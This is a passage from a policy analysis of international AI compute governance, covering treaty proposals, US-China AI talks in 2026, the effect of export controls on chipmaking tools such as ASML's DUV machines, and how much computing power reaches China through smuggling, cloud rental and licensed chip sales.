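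The weakness is that chips that count their operations securely do not exist yet. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the available designs against a hostile owner. According to estimates he cites, a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that a few countries' dominance of chipmaking may end on a similar timescale.

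Millions of older chips would still be in use. Scher and colleagues object to plans that cover only new chips, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. An owner could also refuse to install an update that added a limit.

### Pausing only when the danger appears

A conditional treaty would require less of governments at the start. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a version that sets a compute threshold above which developers would face close oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Ansari lists mutual verification among the treaty's provisions.

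Governments might sign this treaty more readily, because they could keep developing AI until the auditors found a problem. But a pause would then depend on a judgement, and American and Chinese institutes could disagree about the same test results, especially if one country's developer was ahead. The treaty also depends on tests catching the danger in time, which MIRI's researchers doubt. Their draft avoids the problem by banning large training runs outright, though governments would have to give up much more.

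### Whether to build the club first

Advocates of both approaches would use chips as leverage. MIRI's draft would deny chips and tools to countries that stayed out, much as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. The two sides disagree about whether the allies should form a club without China and bargain with it later, or include China from the beginning.

The case for starting with a club of allies is that China needs a reason to sign an agreement. If it can buy all the chips it wants, the allies have little to offer in return for limits on its developers. Salib's proposal to threaten throttling and then trade it away follows the same logic. A club could also test registries and inspections among friendly governments before relying on them with a rival.

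The argument for including China is that excluding it would make a later deal harder to reach. Exclusion gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, as its foreign minister warned in 2023. Chinese chipmakers that grew under the controls would lose from a deal that reopened imports, and so would the officials who funded them. The allies would also find it harder to trade away controls that had been written into law. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, although they think the safety of advanced AI could be a shared interest of the major powers. If an allied club widened those divides, inspections would be harder to agree on.

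The Cold War offers precedents both for excluding a rival and for including one. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, excluded the Soviet Union for as long as that country existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia, which could then block updates to the list of controlled goods. But the Soviet Union was one of the seven nuclear suppliers that began coordinating their exports in the mid-1970s. The two superpowers already had nuclear weapons and were agreeing to keep them from others, whereas the United States and China would be agreeing to limit themselves, which is much harder.

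*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates the bargaining, though it settles little. Language models played thirteen actors affected by the American chip controls of 2022. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members of both the American and Chinese sides. When the models were told to work across the two sides, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction and do not treat it as a finding about governments. They built the actors from public records, mostly in English, so private diplomacy is largely missing. The benchmark also does not score the coalitions for accuracy.

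The best time to bring in China depends on how long the allies' leverage lasts. Every improvement in Chinese chips makes access to allied ones worth less to Beijing. Chips that count their own operations, which could help verify compliance, might not be ready until the 2030s, and a club that waited for them would have less to trade. Sending inspectors could work sooner, but governments would find it far more intrusive. This is a reason for the club to publish its terms of entry at the start, if it can convince Beijing that it would honour them. Neither O'Keefe's Chips for Peace nor Amodei's plan sets such terms for China.

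### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway".

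The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, can mislead because it refers to AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither government has said that the talks are about halting superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

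In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A direct channel would let either side warn the other of a serious AI incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar list and reports that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

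Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's public language was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

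The public record does not show the United States offering to relax chip controls in exchange for limits on AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the talks mentioned AI chips, and the White House had not yet published its own account. The leaders may have discussed chips in private. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reports. Trump suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That concession would depend on the chips' age and would not require China to regulate anything.

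MIRI's plan to build up to its treaty in stages begins with confidence-building and transparency, and the warning channel and the exchange of testing practices would fit there. The later stages need limits, inspectors and an authority with power over American companies. Trump is unlikely to accept those stages, since he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

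As of late November, Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump may have less to offer by then. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. If Congress passes the proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, he could not easily trade those chips for Chinese limits on AI, even if Beijing were willing.

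## Do the tool controls keep advanced chips out of China's reach?

The allies can offer China chips in return for limits on AI only while China struggles to make its own chips. ASML's managers, the Chinese government and some analysts think that controls on chipmaking tools will shorten that period, and that the allies should keep selling China most of these tools.

### The case for leaving the trade open

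A Chinese factory that can buy a Dutch machine has little reason to risk weeks of production on a Chinese one. If it can't get the Dutch machine, it has to buy the Chinese one and help the maker fix its faults. Controls therefore give Chinese toolmakers customers that they could not have won on quality. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes a similar claim about China's whole AI industry. It cites SMIC, whose net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, and notes that Chinese chipmakers can put their profits into research.

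The controls may also weaken the leading toolmakers. A December 2026 Hindustan Times article argues that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western and Japanese toolmakers ahead. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. If a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on research and loses a fifth of its sales, its research budget also falls by a fifth.

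Cutting off China's supply of new DUV machines would also hurt buyers of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without the machines. The same machines make older types of memory chip, and the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to bring down soaring memory prices.

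Opponents of the controls think the allies get little for these costs. The technology site Fudzilla reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the curbs gave the West no extra security.

### The reply from supporters of tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls answer that China decided to replace foreign tools before it lost access to them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites an official Chinese roadmap from September 2015 with the goal of replacing most imports in key industries by 2025. The United States began its current series of chip controls only in April 2018, when it barred sales to the telecoms company ZTE.

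The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes the same point in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. By its count, China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds. The committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use, so controls could hardly make Beijing try harder.

But years of subsidies did not stop Chinese factories from buying foreign tools, because those tools were better. Controls took that choice away. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies now buy more domestic chips partly as a hedge against further controls. The 2015 roadmap shows that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway, but not that it would have built one as quickly without the controls.

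Selling tools to China can also help its toolmakers. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) argues that Chinese engineers gain expertise from the sale and servicing of imported machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, expects China to use ASML's machines to build an industry that will eventually push ASML out of the market.

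Toolmakers' own remarks weaken the argument about research budgets. The House committee quotes Wennink, then head of ASML, as saying that if China were excluded "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary hiccup. The head of the American toolmaker KLA said much the same. The first real test came in 2026, when China's share of ASML's sales fell sharply. ASML still expected to ship about 130 immersion machines, as many as in 2025, and planned to raise its capacity for them by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. But this was during an AI boom, and ASML might find it harder to replace Chinese orders in a slump.

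Supporters of the controls have a weaker answer to concerns about prices. Factories elsewhere would take years to build, and chips could be scarce in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) proposes that governments control only machines precise enough to make advanced chips. But ASML's most popular model in China, the NXT:1980i, can print both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, so this rule would probably also limit production of ordinary chips.

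### What China bought

China bought far more tools after the controls than before them. The House committee collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron), which together have 80–85% of the world market. Their revenue from China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their total sales. The committee did not audit the companies' figures.

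The non-American toolmakers also sold more to Chinese companies on US restriction lists as Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers. This pattern is consistent with backfilling, but the committee doesn't show that the same factories switched suppliers.

ASML's sales show how the buying rose and fell. The table's machine shares come from the Hindustan Times for 2022 and from Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* for later years. The revenue shares, which include servicing, come from Fudzilla, Zhang and the Hindustan Times.

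| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | China's share of ASML's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | – |
| 2023 | – | 26% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% |
| 2026 | 19% in the first quarter, 14% in the second | 19% in the first nine months |

Some of the increase was unrelated to the controls, because ASML was filling orders delayed by earlier supply shortages. But Chinese buyers also knew that tighter rules were coming. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". The Dutch did not require licences for the NXT:1980i until September 2024, a year after their first order took effect.

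The best-known estimate of the resulting stockpile is from Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, former American officials now at the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that Chinese-owned factories imported 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 45 were older and 28 were newer. Chinese factories bought about 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in all.

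The total leaves out foreign-owned factories in China and does not subtract retired or resold machines. It also covers only one type of machine. ASML's head of China told TMTPost (2023) that the country had almost 1,400 ASML machines of all kinds.

Outsiders can't check the CTS figures directly because ASML doesn't publish sales by model and country. Tom's Hardware compared them with ASML's worldwide sales of immersion machines, which were 129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025. If CTS is right, Chinese companies bought about 70% of those machines in each year. Tom's Hardware found the estimate of the overall fleet plausible but questioned some of the other estimates.

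Many of these machines went to factories that make ordinary chips, and Dutch officials can still license such sales. According to Brown and Khan, such a factory could then help make AI chips by upgrading its production line, passing the machine or its main parts to a restricted factory, or processing half-finished wafers for one. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Congress that Chinese buyers stockpile such machines or divert them to more advanced lines, but he did not say how many (Ball 2025).

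### What older machines can print

Chinese chipmakers have gone further with DUV machines than many people expected. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. In late 2025 it made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which comes close to the transistor density of the 5-nanometre generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. But Lee (2026) reports in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that a version of this chip performed like one from a three-year-old flagship phone.

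Each additional exposure raises the cost. Chris Mack, a lithography expert who co-founded the company Fractilia, told Tom's Hardware that three immersion exposures cost about the same as one EUV exposure, so EUV is cheaper when four or more would be needed. Designers can leave more space between features to make repeated exposure more reliable, but this makes the chips larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

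Yield is the other cost. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that about 40% of the chips work when factories use repeated exposure, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC would then need twice as many wafers as a foreign foundry for the same number of working chips. A standard approximation helps to check this:

share of working chips = e^(−defect density × chip area)

SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density for 7-nanometre chips near 0.14 per square centimetre, about double TSMC's for comparable generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. For a large AI processor of 6.5 square centimetres, the formula gives a yield of about 40% at SMIC and 63% at half the defect density. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the yields are 87% and 93%, so SMIC's disadvantage is much greater for AI chips. These results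 support the insiders' 40%, but suggest that the usual 80% applies to smaller chips or counts faulty chips that a company can sell with some parts switched off.

The next generation, 5 nanometres, looks worse. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working chip would cost SMIC almost six times as much as it costs TSMC. China's government might accept this for military chips or a few large training runs, but it would be a heavy burden on companies selling AI services to millions of users.

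David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers may have reached the limit of their tools. Huawei hopes to get around that limit by stacking circuits in layers. Yu Chengdong, who runs its consumer business, said a technique called LogicFolding adds computing power without finer printing, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *В Китае разрабатываются свои машины для EUV-литографии* (2026). He was talking mainly about phones, and stacking doesn't solve the yield problem because the factory still has to print every layer.

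### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary by a factor of four. The House committee reports three of them:

- The US government expected no more than 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.
- Press reports put the figure at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, then Huawei's most powerful chip.
- One outside analysis put it at 800,000, but expected about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce.

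The American Enterprise Institute also cites the 800,000 figure, but says most of those chips used silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions stopped the supply. Therefore, not all of these estimates measure what Chinese factories can make.

By the committee's figures, American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Estimates of Huawei's output range from about 1.4% to 5.7% of that number. The gap in computing power is wider, because many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which are two to four times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. In *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would produce less than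 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year.

A shortage of lithography machines doesn't seem to be keeping Chinese output so low. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year in a fully equipped factory. At that rate, eight machines would be enough for 800,000 a year, and China has about 270.

The American Enterprise Institute reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how many wafers the machines can process. One immersion machine can process at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and DUV machines must repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. At 100 passes per wafer, the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024 could print about 2.2 million wafers a year, each with dozens of AI processors. These figures are ceilings, because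 real factories stop for maintenance and mostly print other chips. Both groups also want tighter controls, which gives them a reason to stress how much China could make. But the ceilings are so far above actual output that China would have more machines than it needs even if the estimates were much too high.

High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit, because the few foreign suppliers cannot freely sell it to China. Brown and Khan say the NXT:1980i can help make HBM2 and HBM2e, which are at least two generations behind what Nvidia uses. An AI chip with such memory would be weaker even if the factory had good yields. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up, and a breakthrough could raise AI chip output faster than another hundred lithography machines would.

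### Why tool controls work slowly

Chip controls affect a country when it builds its next data centre. Tool controls take effect later, because they only prevent production that would have begun after a factory had installed and tuned the machine. Neither takes away the tools that factories already have or the chips that data centres have already bought.

Suppose that Chinese factories have 343 immersion machines and would otherwise buy 90 more a year. A complete ban on new machines would have this effect:

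| Years after the ban | Machines with the ban | Machines without it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 343 | 433 | 21% |
| 2 | 343 | 523 | 34% |
| 3 | 343 | 613 | 44% |

In practice the shortfall would be smaller at first, because new machines take months to reach full production and buyers would rush to place orders before the ban. Carmakers would also run short before AI developers, because a government that values AI chips most could move machines to them from ordinary chips. *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), also from ixbt.com, says that the stockpile could in theory sustain 7-nanometre production for several years, well beyond current needs.

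The EUV controls show how long the delay can be. The Dutch let ASML's licence lapse in 2019, partly on the assumption that making 7-nanometre chips in volume would require EUV, according to ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce*. Three years later, SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without it. The lack of EUV is a much greater handicap now that Chinese chipmakers are trying to go beyond 7 nanometres. By Mack's rule, EUV is cheaper there for layers that would otherwise need four or more exposures. Seven years after the licence lapsed, the lack of EUV may be the main reason that Chinese chips cannot keep up.

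Tool controls are thus of little use in an emergency. If the allies restricted frontier AI in 2027 and wanted to stop Chinese developers from catching up within a year or two, new tool bans would probably have little effect in time, so the allies would have to rely on bans they had imposed years earlier. But the effects of tool controls last because, as CNAS points out, a country that can't make AI chips has to keep buying or smuggling replacements.

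### Chinese-made tools

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House committee. Bernstein estimates that it was under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. If the two series measure the same thing, the share grew by a little under three points a year up to 2023 and about four points a year after that. The faster growth fits the claim that controls speed up a rival industry, though subsidies and experience could explain it too. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require.

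Chinese lithography is much further behind. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) relays press reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun to mass-produce immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with some critical parts from Japan. ASML could ship about 170 in 2027 if it expands as planned. The allies could control the Japanese parts as well as whole machines.

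SMIC has been testing another Chinese machine since September 2025 and hopes to use it in production from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. Neither the maker of the new machines nor its customers have said how many wafers an hour the machines print or how accurately they align. Those figures matter because a machine that prints a fine line once may not do so thousands of times a day. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in volume within two to five years but not to develop EUV tools in the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

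A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Overclock3D's *China sidesteps US ban with EUV chipmaking breakthrough*, which relays a Reuters report. The prototype had not yet made any working chips. The government wanted them by 2028, though 2030 seemed more likely. In 2026, American officials also told ASML they were concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Chen (2026) in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*. A single machine could not supply an industry, but Chinese engineers could study it.

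The history of ASML's machine suggests caution about how soon China could build its own. IAPS says that ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring EUV to market. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts its forecasts from such histories, adding the time the world industry needed to the date when China began. China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works, and it can hire people who have worked on it. But ASML built its machine with the best suppliers in the world. The German company Zeiss is the only maker of ASML's mirrors and lenses, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them.

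### What ending servicing would do

The chipmaking machines already installed in China need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace parts, work that American companies are barred from doing at advanced factories. Ending this service would affect all the installed machines at once, so it could work much faster than refusing new export licences. The MATCH Act would require the service to end, and experts disagree widely about what would result.

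Some of them think the machines would stop working within a year, according to ChinaTalk. Lithography machines wear out lasers, and a worn part can stop the whole machine. ASML owns Cymer, a Californian company that makes the lasers, and the main alternative supplier, Gigaphoton, is Japanese. The allies could therefore cut off the parts as well as the engineers. If the lithography machines failed, Chinese production of advanced chips might stop for some years, in ChinaTalk's view.

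Others point out that most of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron, and could stay and do the same work for a Chinese employer. Beijing RSLaser might supply the lasers, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts. Chinese engineers are also replacing some components themselves to make older machines more accurate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

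ASML could also lose its secrets if it stopped servicing its machines in China. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the maker of the new Chinese DUV machines. That company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. ASML would also lose service revenue, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk.

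The disagreement is partly about how many machines have to fail. Suppose a fifth of the working machines broke down beyond repair each year. Of the 343, about 176 would be left after three years and 112 after five. That would badly hurt ordinary chip production, but AI chips need few machines, and factories could strip the broken ones for parts to keep the best running. However, a poorly maintained machine might align too inaccurately for 7-nanometre chips while still printing 28-nanometre chips well. If machines lose accuracy before they break down, AI chip production would suffer early, and the American Enterprise Institute's proposal to end servicing for the most capable machines would hurt it most.

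ASML has never withdrawn service from a whole country's factories, so the effect is untested. ChinaTalk expects the factories to keep running but struggle for parts, and admits that nobody knows how this would play out. Withdrawing service would also use up the allies' leverage, because once Chinese companies had learned to maintain the machines themselves, a promise to resume servicing would no longer be worth much in a negotiation.

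### China without the controls

Nobody can observe the chip industry China would have had without the controls, so the evidence on their effect comes from a few indirect comparisons.

The House committee compares China's capacity for advanced and older chips. Capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since 2020, when the United States put SMIC on its restriction list. CSIS reports that China has about half of the world's capacity for older chips, which the controls mostly left alone. This gap is what one would expect if the controls worked, but advanced chips are also harder to make, so China might have fallen behind in them anyway.

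A second comparison is with China's own targets. Its 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025, but the first reports of mass production came in July 2026. Even if the controls made Chinese toolmakers work faster, they still missed a target set before the controls. But the committee itself calls the targets optimistic, so China might have missed them without export controls too.

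A third measure is how far SMIC lags behind TSMC. TSMC made 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC did so four years later, in 2022. TSMC made 5-nanometre chips in 2020, and SMIC only came close to matching them in late 2025, so the gap had grown to at least five years. This comparison uses only two points and leaves out differences in the chips' cost and yield.

It is unclear whether the controls have helped or hurt Chinese toolmakers overall. DIIS (2023), a Danish research institute's policy brief, concluded that the controls had slowed them by cutting them off from a global industry where toolmakers learn from their customers. Since then, Chinese toolmakers have lost access to much of that industry but gained domestic customers that would otherwise have bought from ASML or Tokyo Electron. The gain may matter more over time, because Chinese factories can now give them the practice they once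 needed to get abroad.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how long the allies need their advantage. If UBS is right about EUV, China would not have the best tools before the mid-2030s, even if the controls had sped up its efforts somewhat. The risk of speeding up a rival is small for a restriction on frontier AI that lasts a year or two. But the twenty-year pause that MIRI's researchers think might be necessary would give Chinese toolmakers time to replace almost everything the allies now withhold.

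## How much computing power gets past the controls?

Controls on chipmaking tools work slowly, so in its first years a club would depend on keeping finished foreign chips away from outsiders. Outsiders have three ways around this. Smugglers divert controlled chips, taking them to a buyer or country that may not legally have them. Companies rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. Governments also license some sales. (A developer can also copy a better model through distillation, but no chip control could stop that.)

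### Diversion through third countries

Diversion usually starts with an order that looks legal. For example, a trading company in Singapore or Malaysia buys servers and signs paperwork naming a permitted user, and a freight forwarder then sends the servers on to China.

American enforcement relies heavily on exporters checking buyers' names against a government list of barred organisations. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, Burga points out that this check is easy to evade. Anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Once the chips have left, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has them.

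On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with paperwork that falsified who would use them, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips. The servers held Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips as well as gaming cards. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had gone.

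Researchers have to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China by extrapolating from known cases. CNAS (2025) did this for 2024 with a probabilistic model. Its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggling supplied an estimated 1% to 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a median of about 10%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, including undetected smuggling, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if almost nothing went undetected. At the median, more than half of the smuggled compute is undocumented.

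If CNAS's median for 2024 is right, and the chips it counts were about as powerful as an H100, then reaching Epoch AI's median takes another 520,000 H100 equivalents from the other years. Most would have to come from 2025. That is possible, because one smuggled Blackwell counts as more than one H100, but it would mean that smuggling grew very quickly.

Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but this gap is large. It would also exclude any chips that smugglers hid from both countries' customs.

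### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, American rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia without importing them, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rules covered shipments to China and to companies based there, but not the use of chips that somebody else owned elsewhere.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100 equivalents are available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American developers have reserved leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies use only part of that, and cloud firms do not publish how much.

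A rough estimate comes from counting all the compute that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and gets about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen that result, estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million, though he admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million H100 equivalents inside China, which would leave around 0.8 million rented abroad.

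The licence rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed part of this route. It applies if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, at about 16,000 units each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

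The rule also covers ways of hiding the customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a company from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese one, and that sites working as a single pool count together. If a data centre won't name its customers, officials will presume that the exporter knew. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

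The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

But the rule doesn't end rental. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will consider licences case by case, and computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt. A data centre can also stay below the limit. A cluster of 750 H100s running at half its peak speed would need about two months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-R1 took. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take it more than four years, so the limit hinders the largest runs more than runs near the 2025 frontier.

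### Sales that governments license

The United States has barred sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed which weaker chips Nvidia can sell there. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with the early rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence. In July it told Nvidia it would grant those licences, as part of a truce in which China allowed more rare-earth mineral exports. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip".

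In December 2025 Trump cleared the H200, a chip that can train modern large models, for sale to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push to develop its own chips while still denying it the newer Blackwell generation. Each H200 had to pass through the United States, where the government would inspect it and collect a 25% fee.

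The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. Officials would no longer refuse by default to license chips with less than 21,000 units of processing performance and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In return, an exporter had to certify several things:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips.
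- An independent American laboratory would test each shipment, though it could check a sample.
- The buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
- Total shipments of a product to China would not exceed 50% of those to American customers.

Under the last condition, Nvidia could send China one H200 for every two it sold in the United States, so the export limit rose with American demand.

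Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The department approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the department had done a serious security review. The department told reporters that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

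Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that nobody had received any by May, and that in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. The sources disagree about why. The conditions may have slowed sales, and Beijing had considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips.

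By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland.

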